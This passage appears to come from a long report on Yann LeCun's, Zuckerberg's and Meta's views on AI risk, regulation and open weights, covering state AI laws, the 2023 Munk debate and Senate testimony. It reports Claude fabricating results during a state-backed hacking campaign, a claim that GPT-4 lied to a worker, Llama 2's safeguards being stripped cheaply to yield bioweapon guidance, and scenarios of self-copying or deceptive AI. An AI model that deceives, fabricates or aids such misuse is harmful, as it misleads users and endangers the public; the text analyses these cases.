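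According to the Obsolete Newsletter, Google, OpenAI and Meta all strongly opposed the bill. OpenAI argued that such rules should come from the federal government, and Meta argued that the bill would discourage open releases. Anthropic asked for changes, got many of them, and then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. Hinton, Bengio and Russell supported the bill, while LeCun, Ng and the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li opposed it. The legislature passed it in August 2024, and Newsom vetoed it a month later, partly because it ignored smaller models that might be just as dangerous.

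Two of the three companies that LeCun had accused of wanting regulation opposed the most serious attempt at it, as did his own employer. A defender of his view could reply that large companies prefer a regulator they can influence, and that OpenAI's wish for federal rules shows this. That is possible, but if supporting and opposing a bill both count as signs of capture, we cannot use a company's lobbying to judge whether the accusation is true.

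Later state laws are even harder to describe as a trap for small companies. California's SB 53, which Wiener also wrote and Newsom signed in September 2025, places its heaviest duties on companies that develop the most advanced models and have annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a safety framework explaining how they test for catastrophic risks and respond to them. New York's RAISE Act uses the same revenue threshold in its final form and takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). The $50 million company in the example above would be exempt from these duties in both states. The drawback of a revenue threshold is that it also exempts a start-up with billions from investors and no sales, however dangerous its model.

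Anthropic endorsed SB 53. It already published a safety framework, so the law required little change from it and made other large companies do what it was already doing. This gives Anthropic a commercial advantage over rivals of similar size, but not over the open-source start-ups LeCun said he was defending.

### The espionage report of November 2025

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers it believed were sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about thirty organizations and had broken into a few of them. It estimated that the AI had done 80 to 90% of the work. US Senator Chris Murphy responded by calling for AI regulation to be made a national priority. "You're being played by people who want regulatory capture," LeCun told him, adding that Anthropic and companies like it were using dubious studies to frighten people so that regulation would eliminate open models.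 The Decoder's *LeCun accuses Anthropic of exploiting AI cyberattack fears for regulatory capture* notes that David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, had also accused Anthropic of a capture strategy "based on fear-mongering".

Some outside experts shared LeCun's doubts about the report. Dan Tentler, a security researcher, told Ars Technica that he did not believe attackers could get these models to obey them more than anyone else could. Fellow researcher Kevin Beaumont said the attackers had invented nothing new, and he criticized Anthropic for leaving out the technical traces that defenders use to look for the same intruders. Anthropic admitted that Claude had sometimes made up results, including passwords that did not work. These criticisms concern how much the AI did alone and how useful the report was to defenders, but they do not show that the attack never happened. The Hugging Face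 break-in of July 2026 later made a high degree of autonomy more plausible.

The case does not settle LeCun's point about open models. The hackers used a closed model, so the attack itself gave no reason to restrict open ones. Anthropic could cite its detection of the hackers as a reason to keep models on a company's own servers, where the company can watch for abuse. That conclusion suits Anthropic's business, but closed models do allow this kind of monitoring.

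### The call to slow down and LeCun's answer in 2026

In July 2026, Hassabis, who in 2023 had denied seeking capture, proposed an AI standards body modeled on FINRA, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). FINRA is the private organization that oversees American brokerage firms under government supervision. Hassabis had briefed the Trump administration, European officials and the heads of rival labs before going public, and he hoped the body would be working before the end of the year. Stigler's theory gives reason for caution, since brokerage firms pay for FINRA and help govern it. A similar AI body's independence would depend on who appointed its board and whether small and open-source developers had seats.

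Two months later, Amodei called on the industry to slow improvements to its models so that alignment, monitoring and security work could catch up. Altman agreed. The Indian Express' *The AI safety debate* reports that Nadella backed "deliberate pacing" but warned against leaving oversight to a handful of companies, and that some executives and investors thought the warnings could give the largest companies a regulatory moat. Unlike a compliance cost, a limit on the most advanced models constrains the leaders first and gives smaller companies time to catch up. It protects the leaders only if it also stops others from passing them, or if the leaders agree among themselves to compete less. *Yann LeCun considère les craintes d'une "IA-pocalypse" ou d'une extinction de l'humanité*, a French article from October 2026, links to a report of a complaint that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI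 broke antitrust law by agreeing to slow AI development.

In his answer to Forlini in the Fortune interview of 1 October 2026, LeCun called Amodei "deluded". He called effective altruism, a movement many of whose members prioritize existential risks, "super toxic", as *‘I think he’s completely deluded’* (Constantin, 2026) also reported. According to *Yann LeCun contro il CEO di Anthropic Dario Amodei* (De Agostini, 2026), LeCun said that regulatory capture worried him more than extinction did, and that telling people AI could kill everyone was destructive, frightened the public, and was the worst marketing campaign imaginable for the industry.

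These remarks weaken the charge of cynicism LeCun made in 2023, because a deluded man believes what he says. If the warnings are also terrible marketing, they hurt Amodei with customers, and any profit would have to come through regulation. LeCun could still be right that a sincere and unpopular campaign would produce rules that favor Anthropic. But he would need to show which rules, and the laws that California and New York have passed do not support his case.

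LeCun again argued for open models in a keynote at the UN's Open Source Week in 2026, drawing an analogy with the printing press and speaking of "medieval obscurantism". Belshaw (2026) published the transcript in *On the importance of Open Source AI* and noted that LeCun was putting money and effort into Tapestry, a project in which a global consortium would train a shared model for countries to adapt. Rules that restricted open models would also hurt that project, so his own warnings about regulation are open to the same suspicion he directs at Amodei.

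### Are the warnings true?

The sincerity of the people who warn about AI and the effect of their rules on competition cannot settle whether AI could cause a catastrophe. Similarly, alcohol damages the liver even if bootleggers profit when liquor stores close.

A company's motives do affect how strongly its warning counts as evidence. Suppose you think there is a 10% chance that a new model is dangerous, and its maker then announces that it is. If the company is equally likely to say this whether or not it is true, your estimate should stay at 10%. If the company is twice as likely to say it when it is true, the odds double from 1:9 to 2:9, and your estimate should rise to about 18%. Suspicion of the company can justify disregarding its warning, but it gives no reason to go below 10%. LeCun would need such a reason to support his "zero concerns" about extinction.

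When a warning is suspect, it is better to look for evidence from people who gain nothing by it. David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, told The Indian Express that he wanted an indefinite international moratorium on building more powerful AI, which would also apply to Anthropic and OpenAI. Hugging Face itself disclosed the July 2026 break-in, though it depends on open models and had more to lose than to gain from rules against them.

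## The public debates and what they changed

LeCun made most of his case in interviews and posts, where he could choose which objections to answer. On 22 June 2023 he had to defend it at the Munk Debates, a Canadian series on major public questions, before an audience at Roy Thomson Hall in Toronto. The motion was that "AI research and development poses an existential threat".

Bengio argued for the motion alongside Max Tegmark, the MIT physicist who would accuse LeCun of snark and corporate lobbying that October. LeCun's partner was Melanie Mitchell, who studies AI and cognition at the Santa Fe Institute. She had already opposed Stuart Russell on a similar motion in the same series, according to CHAI's *Stuart Russell on The Munk Debates* (2021).

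### What the four speakers argued

Tegmark opened by saying that technology grows more destructive as it grows more powerful, from rocks to bombs to nuclear weapons. He thought LeCun's method of refining a machine after each failure would not work for something as powerful as superhuman AI, according to Video Highlight's automated summary of the recording, *Munk Debate on Artificial Intelligence*.

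He described three routes to extinction in an interview with the moderator, Rudyard Griffiths, before the event (Griffiths, 2023). An AI might pursue a goal that conflicts with ours. A person who wants to kill as many people as possible might get an AI that obeys them. Or companies, armies and governments that hand their decisions to AI might outcompete those that don't, until people are neither in control nor needed.

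Bengio put more weight on misuse. He told Griffiths that once many people had access to machines smarter than us, it was "almost certain" that somebody would, through malice or misunderstanding, give them instructions that led to a major catastrophe. He also thought that almost any goal gives a machine a reason to preserve itself. He did not consider GPT-4 dangerous, because it could not deliberate before answering. That ability might take a few years or decades to develop, and he would have been worried even if it took 20 years, because governments had done little about climate change for so long.

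LeCun repeated his turbojet comparison and presented his design with built-in objectives. He told Griffiths that human-level AI would not "just emerge", since people would have to build it deliberately. He cited nuclear-powered cars and Project Orion, a US plan for a nuclear-powered spacecraft, as precedents for stopping when a technology proved unsafe. Orion is an awkward example because engineers did not simply decide to stop; the 1963 treaty that banned nuclear explosions in space helped to end it.

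Mitchell thought superhuman AI was too far off to take seriously. She told Griffiths that current systems had no desires or agency, and that misuse was the only plausible danger. Even then, she expected society's many safeguards to prevent extinction. She also objected to how journalists reported the evidence. The New York Times had written that GPT-4 hired a human worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a test that keeps bots off websites, and lied to him. Mitchell looked into the story and found that a person had suggested hiring a worker and typed everything in, because the model had no access to the web.

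### Where they answered each other

Tegmark asked how LeCun would stop people from misusing powerful AI. iNFOnews' *AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio to focus on safer uses of AI* quotes LeCun's answer that there are "many more good guys" who can use more powerful AI. His example was social media, where companies use AI to remove terrorist propaganda and hate speech. But these companies can delete harmful posts because they control the platform where the attack happens, whereas nobody can delete a virus, and its maker needs to succeed only once. LeCun's answer also assumes that the good guys' AI is under control, which was part of the debate.

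Mitchell called it a fallacy to imagine a machine that was smarter than people in every respect but lacked a common-sense understanding of them. If such a machine were told to fix climate change, it would know that nobody wanted it to exterminate humanity. The other side replied that greater intelligence would only have made Hitler more dangerous. Mitchell's argument is a good answer to the worry that a machine will misunderstand its instructions, but it doesn't address a machine that understands them and disregards them.

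Bengio pointed out that LeCun would not keep offering ways to make AI safe unless there was "a problem that needs to be fixed", as quoted in *Munk Debate on AI* (2025). LeCun had told Griffiths that LLMs would be "intrinsically unsafe" if they could reach human-level intelligence just by growing larger, though he did not believe they could. He also said that nobody had built his own alternative, so "we don't know if it works". He then said that he had a solution and wasn't worried.

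LeCun's reassurance depended on his forecast that LLMs of the existing kind would disappear within five years, replaced by something more controllable. That forecast runs until June 2028, but in autumn 2026 the leading AI systems were still LLMs.

LeCun and Mitchell also disagreed about when human-level AI would arrive. LeCun thought it might be five to 20 years away, close to Bengio's and Tegmark's estimates. Mitchell rejected the motion mainly because she thought it was much further off. If she was right, LeCun's guardrails would not be needed for a long time. During the debate, one speaker compared the dispute to sailing toward a possible waterfall. Bengio feared that there was one, Mitchell doubted it, and LeCun expected to find a solution as the boat got closer.

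### The cruxes

Steven Byrnes, the critic of LeCun's 2022 design, sided with Bengio and Tegmark but thought all four debaters had talked past one another. The motion mentioned neither LLMs nor a date, yet the speakers spent much of their time discussing both. Byrnes argued that if astronomers found a giant meteor due to hit the Earth in 2123, everyone would call it an existential threat today, so the weaknesses of GPT-4 were a poor argument against the motion. He also criticized Bengio for nearly suggesting that AI was worth worrying about only if it would arrive within 20 years.

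The speakers also set different standards for what counts as a threat. Tegmark said his side was arguing only that the risk was "not zero percent", while LeCun called it "negligible". These claims can both be true, because a negligible risk can still be above zero. LeCun compared the risk to that of an asteroid wiping out humanity, which Tegmark put at one in 100 million. With eight billion people alive, that is an expected loss of 80 lives, whereas a 1% risk is an expected loss of 80 million. Many technologies would meet Tegmark's standard, and agreeing that a risk is above zero is little help in deciding what to do about it.

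Byrnes identified a related confusion about whether to count the risk before or after people try to reduce it. Fires rarely spread through modern cities, so an outsider may think they are not much of a problem. A fire chief thinks about them all the time, because fire departments and building codes have to keep working to stop them from spreading. LeCun said there was no existential risk because engineers would solve the problem, while Bengio and Tegmark wanted people to acknowledge the risk so that someone would solve it.

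Mitchell and Tegmark disagreed most about the burden of proof. Mitchell wanted scientific evidence before anyone spoke of extinction, while Tegmark wanted AI companies to show that their systems were safe before releasing them, as drug makers must. Byrnes thought Mitchell's standard was too strict. He argued that if telescopes showed a fleet of alien spaceships approaching, no tested model could give the probability that they would destroy us, but nobody would call it negligible. Mitchell could answer that astronomers would at least have seen the fleet. In MLST's *Munk Debate on AI Commentary*, the podcasters Tim Scarfe and David Foster likewise found that Tegmark had given no credible mechanism for extinction.

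Mitchell and Tegmark were partly answering different questions. Anyone who claims a 10% chance of extinction should be able to justify the number, and a company that wants to release a powerful system should be able to show that it is safe. These demands are compatible. Accepting the motion also doesn't commit anyone to a particular policy. Byrnes, for example, thought AI could well cause extinction but was mildly opposed to a ban on training large models.

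### The vote

Before the debate, 67% of the audience supported the motion and 33% opposed it, and 92% said they might change their minds. When the electronic vote failed at the end, Griffiths asked for a show of hands. He provisionally called it a draw and said the organizers would email ticket holders a ballot within a day.

Reports of the result differ. Karl von Wendt's *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk* (2023), a forum post by a supporter of the motion, first gave 61% for and 39% against, taken from the end of the video. According to a comment under his post, the organizers later published 64% and 36%. Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) records a three-point swing and a win for LeCun and Mitchell, while Global Nerdy's *The Munk Debate on AI R&D* gives a four-point swing. Rounding could explain the one-point difference between the swings. For example,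 if support fell from 67.4% to 63.6%, the rounded percentages would be three points apart, but the actual drop of 3.8 points would round to four.

LeCun and Mitchell won because they gained votes, although almost two-thirds of the people who voted still disagreed with them. Even the gain is uncertain, since the number of people who returned the emailed ballot is unknown. In a hall of 1,000 people where nobody changed their mind, the result would be 64% to 36% if half of the motion's 670 supporters and 57% of its 330 opponents voted by email. A small difference in response rates could therefore have produced the entire gain.

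A notice from Munk Debates (2023) stated that only 3% of the audience had changed their opinions, but the totals show only a net swing of three points. If 13% of the audience had turned against the motion and 10% had come round to it, the swing would be the same, but 23% would have changed their minds. The format may also favor the less popular side. One reader of von Wendt's post suggested that people who hear two sets of clever experts disagree tend to move toward a 50-50 split, whatever the experts say.

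The vote shows that an hour or more of argument from two prominent scientists did not increase support for the motion, even though most of the voters had said they could be persuaded. This is useful to anyone who campaigns on AI risk, but it is not evidence about the risk itself. It also does not show what the wider public thought, because the voters had bought tickets to a debate about AI.

### From old friends to Amodei's character

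In Hinton and Bengio, LeCun was also disagreeing with old colleagues. He had worked with Hinton in Toronto in the late 1980s, and the three wrote a well-known review of deep learning for Nature in 2015. Before the debate, LeCun called Hinton "an old friend" and respectfully explained Hinton's alarm to Griffiths. He said Hinton had had "some sort of epiphany" a few months earlier, when he realized that human-level AI might be 20 years away instead of 50 or 100, and had begun to think about the consequences. LeCun said he had considered those consequences long before and did not believe that an intelligent system would necessarily dominate.

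He also called Bengio a friend and described him as more concerned about immediate threats than about an AI takeover. This was only half right, because Bengio began with misuse in his own interview but went on to explain how a machine might try to control or fool people to reach its goal.

At that point LeCun was still disputing claims, but by October 2023 he was disputing the motives of Altman, Hassabis and Amodei, though he still treated Hinton and Bengio as sincere. In June 2025 a user of Threads, Meta's social network, asked him whether Amodei was a "doomer", a promoter of AI hype or both. LeCun replied that Amodei was a doomer who kept working on human-level AI anyway, so he had to be "intellectually dishonest and/or morally corrupt", as The Decoder reported. The only other explanation he offered was a "huge superiority complex", a charge he had made against AI leaders in 2023.

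Hinton and Bengio do well by this test. Hinton had left Google, and Bengio announced at the end of the Toronto debate that he would move his research toward safety and harmless uses such as health care. But LeCun left out another explanation for Amodei's conduct, which is that he may believe that AI is dangerous, that others will build it regardless, and that a careful company among the leaders will make a bad outcome less likely. Anthropic has long given this as its reason for existing. The reasoning may be mistaken, and it is convenient for a company that sells AI, but someone can sincerely believe it.

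LeCun's opponents questioned motives too. Von Wendt called LeCun's optimism "almost ridiculous" and was not sure whether it was sincere or came from LeCun's job at Meta. But the debate improved his opinion of LeCun, who had at least recognized how powerful advanced AI could be. Tegmark, without naming anyone, complained to Griffiths about "risk denialism" and compared it to the film *Don't Look Up*, in which people refuse to take an approaching comet seriously.

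### Did anyone change position?

Only Bengio, of the four, had clearly changed his mind, and he did so before the debate. He told Griffiths that recent progress had persuaded him, particularly because it had come from more computing power and data rather than new scientific ideas. In March 2023 he had joined more than 1,000 technology experts in calling for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. The signatories included engineers from Meta, so LeCun did not speak for everyone at the company. The debate does not seem to have brought Bengio and LeCun any closer. By 2025 Bengio had become even more worried, and in 2026 LeCun claimed "zero concerns" about extinction.

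In Toronto, Bengio described an informal poll he had taken at a workshop. He had asked reinforcement learning researchers for a show of hands, and their estimates ranged from 10% to 50%. Von Wendt first reported this as the probability of an existential catastrophe. Bengio corrected him in the comments, explaining that he had asked about the arrival of superhuman AI.

A much larger survey followed in October 2023, when Katja Grace and colleagues at the research group AI Impacts questioned 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. Depending on how the question was worded, between 38% and 51% saw at least a 10% chance that advanced AI would lead to an outcome as bad as human extinction, and the median answer was 5% or 10%. About two-thirds nevertheless thought superhuman AI was more likely to turn out well than badly.

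Only about 15% of the researchers invited took part, and people who worry about AI may have been more willing to answer. Knowing how to build AI does not make someone good at forecasting its effects, and the answers changed with the wording of the questions, so they are not precise estimates. Even so, the survey makes it hard to present concern about extinction as a fringe view in the field. LeCun's comparison with an asteroid put his estimate of the risk far below the typical respondent's, although most respondents were still optimists.

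## Zuckerberg's stance from 2017 to 2025

Zuckerberg gave his views in a live broadcast, interviews, remarks to senators and two open letters, and did not debate AI researchers in public as LeCun did. His views also changed more than LeCun's. In 2017 he thought talk of an AI catastrophe was irresponsible, but by 2025 he expected superintelligence soon and wrote that it would raise new safety concerns.

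### The quarrel with Musk

Zuckerberg first tried in private to persuade Elon Musk to tone down his warnings about AI. According to Cade Metz's book *Genius Makers*, he brought Facebook researchers, including LeCun, to a 2014 meeting with Musk to help. Metz writes that Zuckerberg did not want lawmakers to think companies like Facebook would do harm by rushing into AI. When an interviewer asked him in 2016 whether fear of an AI takeover was valid or hysterical, he answered, "more hysterical."

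Zuckerberg's disagreement with Musk became public on 23 July 2017, when Zuckerberg took viewers' questions on Facebook Live (Rappler, 2017). One viewer mentioned an interview in which Musk had called AI his largest fear for the future (World Economic Forum, 2017). Zuckerberg said he was optimistic and did not understand people who "drum up these doomsday scenarios". He called such talk "really negative" and "pretty irresponsible".

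Musk, who had recently told American state governors that AI was the greatest risk they faced, replied on Twitter two days later. He wrote that he had talked to Zuckerberg about this and that "his understanding of the subject is limited". Zuckerberg posted the same day about an award for a Facebook AI paper at a computer vision conference, which Fortune (2017) took as a hint that he knew more than Musk thought. The award was good evidence that Facebook could build AI, but it had no bearing on whether people could control much more capable systems.

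Zuckerberg called the warnings irresponsible because he expected AI to prevent car crashes and diagnose disease, so slowing it down would lead to more deaths. That is a real drawback of delay, but it does not make the danger imaginary. He accepted that people could misuse AI. In the broadcast, he said that technology "can generally always be used for good and bad", so its makers have to be careful (SlashGear, *Billionaire AI Battle*, 2017).

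### Llama 2 at the Senate forum

By 2023 Zuckerberg was defending a product, Meta's first LLaMA model. Meta had shared it with researchers that February, and someone leaked the weights. In a letter dated 6 June (U.S. Senate, 2023), members of a subcommittee on privacy and technology asked him how Meta had assessed the risk and how it was changing its practices now that the model was available to anyone. The following month, Meta itself published the weights of the model's successor, Llama 2.

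On 13 September 2023, Senator Chuck Schumer hosted technology executives and their critics at a closed forum on AI. More than 20 attended, and all raised their hands when he asked whether the government should intervene, according to the Press Herald. They agreed much less about open models. Tristan Harris, co-founder of the Center for Humane Technology, said his team had needed only $800 and a few hours to remove the safety controls from Llama 2, which then gave instructions for making a biological weapon. Zuckerberg replied that anyone could find that information on the internet.

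People who were present later said that the weapon was anthrax and that Zuckerberg had mentioned YouTube as a place to find a guide. Harris denied that YouTube had such guides and said Llama 2 gave far more detail. Neither claim settles how dangerous the model was, because instructions can sound convincing and still fail in a laboratory. Amodei had told Congress that even Anthropic's best models, which were much stronger than Llama 2, could not reliably give such instructions. Harris had better evidence about the safeguards. If $800 was enough to remove them, they would not protect anyone from a later model that could give working instructions.

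In *Mark Zuckerberg's Remarks at AI Forum*, Zuckerberg (2023) told the senators that Meta's staff were "not zealots" about open source and did not release everything. He gave four reasons for openness. First, he argued that the United States should set the technical standard, and warned that the next leading open model came from Abu Dhabi. Second, he said Meta could build in safeguards, while cloud companies added filters to the versions "most people will actually use". Third, he argued that outside scrutiny would make the models more secure, and fourth, that wide access would help smaller businesses compete. But if AI came close to superintelligence, he said, the balance would shift and "we'll reconsider this approach".

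Zuckerberg's position on releasing models openly was closer to Altman's than their rivalry suggested. Altman told reporters outside the forum that some models were fine to release openly but that some future ones might not be.

### When Meta would keep a model closed

In April 2024, Zuckerberg told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he had not committed to releasing everything Meta built. He said Meta would keep a model closed if there was "some qualitative change in what the thing is capable of" and releasing it seemed irresponsible. He was willing to give away even a $10 billion model if it passed safety tests and everyone involved benefited, according to The Decoder's *Why Meta CEO Mark Zuckerberg is willing to give away*.

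When Patel asked what kind of change would make him hesitate, Zuckerberg did not name a particular behavior. He said that Llama 2 had already learned things that could help people commit violent acts, and that Meta had worked to keep it from outputting them. He cared about whether Meta could mitigate a harmful behavior once it appeared.

Patel pointed out that anyone with the weights can undo such training. He imagined a future model that could look at a failed smallpox sample and explain what to change. "That's true," Zuckerberg said, and he agreed that some people would try to remove the safeguards. His condition for release is therefore much harder to meet, because Meta should count only the measures that survive release. Zuckerberg mentioned one such measure, leaving certain knowledge out of the training data.

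Zuckerberg worried more about an untrustworthy company or hostile government having a far stronger AI than anyone else. He compared such a group to a hacker who could travel back in time a year or two, knowing every security hole found since, and break into almost any system. He thought that if AI was widespread, defenders would have it too and could fix the holes first.

When Patel asked whether the same was true of bioweapons, Zuckerberg said he did not know. He added that it made sense to worry about them, and that a sufficiently bad actor could be a risk if nobody had AI to counter the threat. LeCun's "good guys" argument in Toronto had the same weakness, since a vaccine takes months to develop and produce, and people still have to take it.

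Zuckerberg also expected more warning than some of the people he disagreed with. He said in another interview that month that nothing Meta or its competitors would work on in the next year was "in the ballpark" of existential risk. He told Patel that physical limits made an overnight jump from moderate to extreme intelligence unlikely. Many data centers then used 50 to 100 megawatts of power, and nobody had built one that used a gigawatt, about as much as a large nuclear plant produces. New power plants and transmission lines would take years to approve and build.

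### "Open Source AI Is the Path Forward"

In July 2024, Meta released Llama 3.1 and called its largest version the first open-source model at the frontier, according to Transformer. Zuckerberg published an essay with it, *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, which contains his fullest argument that open weights make AI safer. He divided the possible harm into two kinds:

- Unintentional harm is damage that the people running a system did not want. Bad health advice is an everyday example. He also put runaway AI here, such as a model that copies itself or pursues a goal at humanity's expense.
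- Intentional harm is what happens when someone uses a model to hurt people.

Zuckerberg thought open models were safer against unintentional harm because more people could examine them. "Historically, open-source software has been more secure for this reason," he wrote, as quoted by TIME. He counted most catastrophic science-fiction scenarios as unintentional harm, so his answer to the fear of losing control of AI relied mostly on this one sentence about software.

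On intentional harm, he repeated the argument he had made to Harris that a model is dangerous only if it helps people do more than they could with a search engine. He accepted that individuals might one day use AI to invent new kinds of harm, but he expected governments and large companies to hold them in check by running AI on far more computing power. He treated states as a separate problem, arguing that keeping American models closed would not keep them from China because spies could steal a file small enough to fit on a thumb drive. TIME also noted his suggestion that companies selling access to closed models might warn about open ones out of self-interest, a milder form of LeCun's accusation of regulatory capture.

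The comparison with open-source software is partly right. Researchers who have a model's weights can study its internal workings and retrain it, which they cannot do through a chat window. But programmers write source code for people to read, while weights are billions of numbers that even the developer cannot interpret with confidence. Publishing the weights lets more people look for a dangerous tendency but doesn't guarantee that anyone will find it.

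### What happens after someone finds a flaw

The comparison also fails once someone finds a problem. When researchers discover a security flaw in open-source software, its developers publish a fix, and users install it because the flaw puts them at risk. A dangerous model mostly puts other people at risk, so someone who wants help with a pathogen has no reason to install a safer version and can keep using the old one. Meta cannot recall that copy or shut it down, as the LLaMA leak had already shown.

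The harm Zuckerberg called unintentional overlaps with deliberate misuse, because someone could remove a model's safeguards, tell it to keep itself running, and then lose control of it. If the model copied itself to other computers, stopping it would require finding every copy. Open weights may have helped researchers notice this tendency beforehand, but they would also have let more people trigger it.

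Testing each model before release reduces the danger but does not remove it. Suppose tests miss a dangerous ability in 2% of models, independently each time. Over ten releases, the chance of releasing at least one dangerous model is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%. A company with closed models would make the same mistake just as often, but it could withdraw the model when someone discovered the problem. New tools and further training can also give a model abilities it did not have when its developer tested it.

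Zuckerberg's point about theft is a good reply about governments, because a closed model that spies have stolen is no easier to recall than an open one. It is a weaker reply about individuals, few of whom could break into Meta. His search-engine test is a sensible way to judge a particular model. If Llama 2 added nothing to what a terrorist could easily find, publishing it added little risk of that kind, whether or not Meta could take it back. But the result depends on the model, so the test cannot support a general claim that open weights are safer.

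### Superintelligence comes into sight

Zuckerberg spoke to Patel again in spring 2025, after the launch of Llama 4 (*Mark Zuckerberg*). Patel said some rival labs believed that once AI could do software engineering and AI research by itself, it would improve itself in weeks or months as much as Meta had improved Llama over several years. Zuckerberg found this "pretty compelling". Meta was building its own agents to speed up work on Llama, and he guessed that AI would write most of the code for that work within 12 to 18 months.

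He still doubted that the change would be very fast, and gave an example from Meta's advertising business. The company had tried to automate the design of experiments on its ad system, but its staff already had more good ideas than they could test. Each test needed computing power and hundreds of thousands or millions of users, so a machine that produced more ideas would not help until its ideas were better than theirs. This is a good example of a bottleneck, but AI research mostly needs computers to run experiments, not millions of users. Better algorithms can also get more out of the chips a company already has, without waiting for a new power plant.

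On 30 July 2025, Zuckerberg published a short letter titled *Personal Superintelligence*. He wrote that Meta had begun to see glimpses of its AI systems improving themselves, slowly but undeniably, and that superintelligence was "now in sight". He proposed giving everyone a personal superintelligence that knows them well and helps them reach their own goals.

| Question | July 2024 essay | July 2025 letter |
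|---|---|---|
| When might superintelligence arrive? | Gives no forecast and treats runaway AI as a distant possibility | "Now in sight", with the rest of the decade likely to be decisive |
| How safe is advanced AI? | Open models should be safer against both kinds of harm | Superintelligence will raise "novel safety concerns" |
| What should Meta release? | Sets no point at which it would stop releasing weights | Meta must be careful about what it releases |
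| Who should have AI? | As many people and organizations as possible | Everyone, through a personal assistant |
| What should people fear? | A few companies controlling AI | A central effort to automate all valuable work, leaving people to live on handouts |
| Will AI be good for people? | Yes, in work, science and everyday life | Yes, and he is "extremely optimistic" |

Nolan (2025), in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful’*, read the line about releases as a shift that might lead Meta to publish less. It was a shift from the essay, but Zuckerberg's openness had always been conditional, even though the essay left the conditions out. He had told senators in 2023 that he would reconsider openness as superintelligence approached, and he repeated a similar condition to Patel in 2024. By July 2025 he thought superintelligence was close, so by the condition he gave the senators, it was time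 to reconsider.

Calling the concerns "novel" also weakens Zuckerberg's 2024 argument, because the history of open-source software is a less useful guide to AI if the dangers are new. He did not describe these concerns or say how Meta would deal with them. Tech Policy Press (2025) complained that people were already using AI for deepfake pornography and harassment, and saw no evidence that he had thought through what they would do with more powerful AI.

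Zuckerberg still distrusted concentrated control, but he now proposed a different remedy. In the essay, anyone could take a model and run it on their own computers, outside Meta's control. The letter describes an assistant that uses devices such as glasses to see what its user sees and hear what its user hears, and it does not promise that users will get the weights. Even if billions of people used the assistant on Meta's servers, one company would control it.

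### How he differed from LeCun

Zuckerberg and LeCun both wanted open models and feared that a few companies would control AI. Zuckerberg told Patel in 2024 that intelligence seemed separable from consciousness and agency, which is close to LeCun's view that an intelligent machine need not want power.

LeCun thought LLMs were a dead end, while Zuckerberg took the first signs of self-improvement in Meta's existing systems as evidence that superintelligence was near. Zuckerberg therefore could not argue that AI was safe because superintelligence was far off. In an August 2026 essay, he named "balance of power as the foundation of safety", according to PPC Land.

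Both men expected people to have time to adapt, but for different reasons. LeCun thought researchers still lacked some basic ideas, and no one can plan when those will be discovered. Zuckerberg thought data centers and power plants would take years to build. In the July 2025 letter, he wrote that Meta had the money and expertise to build them.

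## What Meta's policy executives told governments

Officials drafting AI rules needed a more definite position from Meta than the conditions Zuckerberg gave to podcasters. Nick Clegg provided it until he left, and then Joel Kaplan did, with LeCun as an expert witness. The three asked governments to regulate the uses of AI and leave research alone, to deal with present harms before speculative ones, and to treat open weights as infrastructure that everyone can build on. They seldom asked governments to decide whether machines would want power. Over the same period, Meta signed two sets of promises about dangerous AI and refused to sign a third.

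### Clegg and the White House commitments

On 19 July 2023, the day after Meta published Llama 2, Clegg told BBC radio that the hype had run ahead of the technology. He said many existential warnings were about models that could think for themselves and reproduce, which did not exist yet. He said the models Meta was giving away fell far short of that and "in many ways they're quite stupid", according to The Irish Times' *Talk of AI dangers has ‘run ahead of the technology’* (2023). Taylor (2023), in *Meta top exec Nick Clegg says A.I. large language models are actually*, reported the remark as being about LLMs in general.

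The remark was a fair description of Llama 2, but it was less useful to lawmakers, because laws take years to write and then apply to later models. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, and its duties for models like Llama began in August 2025. By then, the best models were far more capable than Llama 2.

Two days after the interview, Clegg represented Meta at the White House, where Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI accepted eight voluntary commitments. Each company promised to:

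- have its own staff and outsiders attack its models to find dangerous behavior, a practice called red-teaming, and to look for help with biological, chemical or radiological weapons, hacking ability, and a model's capacity to copy itself;
- share information about such dangers with governments and other companies;
- protect unreleased model weights from intruders and disloyal employees;
- encourage outsiders to find and report flaws;
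- help people recognize AI-generated sound and images, for example with watermarks;
- publish each model's abilities, limits and unsuitable uses;
- give priority to research on harms to society, such as bias and loss of privacy;
- build AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change.

Clegg had said that self-reproducing AI did not exist, and Meta now agreed to test for it. The two positions are compatible, because a company can consider today's models harmless and still test stronger ones. The commitments also required little of Meta. The model-specific ones covered only models more powerful than GPT-4 and all others already released, so Llama 2 was exempt. The security commitment applied only to unreleased weights, so Meta could keep publishing its own. Companies could not be fined for breaking the commitments.

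### LeCun's testimony to the Senate

In June 2023 LeCun called existential worries "preposterous". *Testimony of Yann LeCun* (2023), his written statement to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence on 19 September, did not mention extinction or loss of control. He named safety and access as the two defining issues and presented the open sharing of current technology as a way to start addressing both. He added that not every model can or should be open, and he welcomed work with regulators on standards for transparency, red-teaming and safety measures. He wrote that Meta had joined the White House commitments because they reflected things it had been building into its products for years.

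In the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence transcript *Open Hearing* (2024), Senator Jon Ossoff asks LeCun whether he wants the government to require openness. LeCun says no, but adds that it should not regulate open models out of existence either. He argues that openness is how to make the basic technology safe, and describes this as his view "personally and also Meta's policy." He compares AI models to the software that runs the internet, which he says became open because open platforms were more secure and easier to adapt.

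Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist who testified beside LeCun, accepted the comparison for basic protocols but doubted that it applied to specific, powerful models. He noted that OpenAI could set rules for ChatGPT and keep Chinese developers out because people could use it only through OpenAI's servers. LeCun had argued that open models would keep the United States ahead of its adversaries, but he confirmed to another senator that the Chinese company Alibaba was offering Llama 2 on its cloud service outside China. Open release may still have helped American companies more than Chinese ones, but it did not let Meta choose who benefited.

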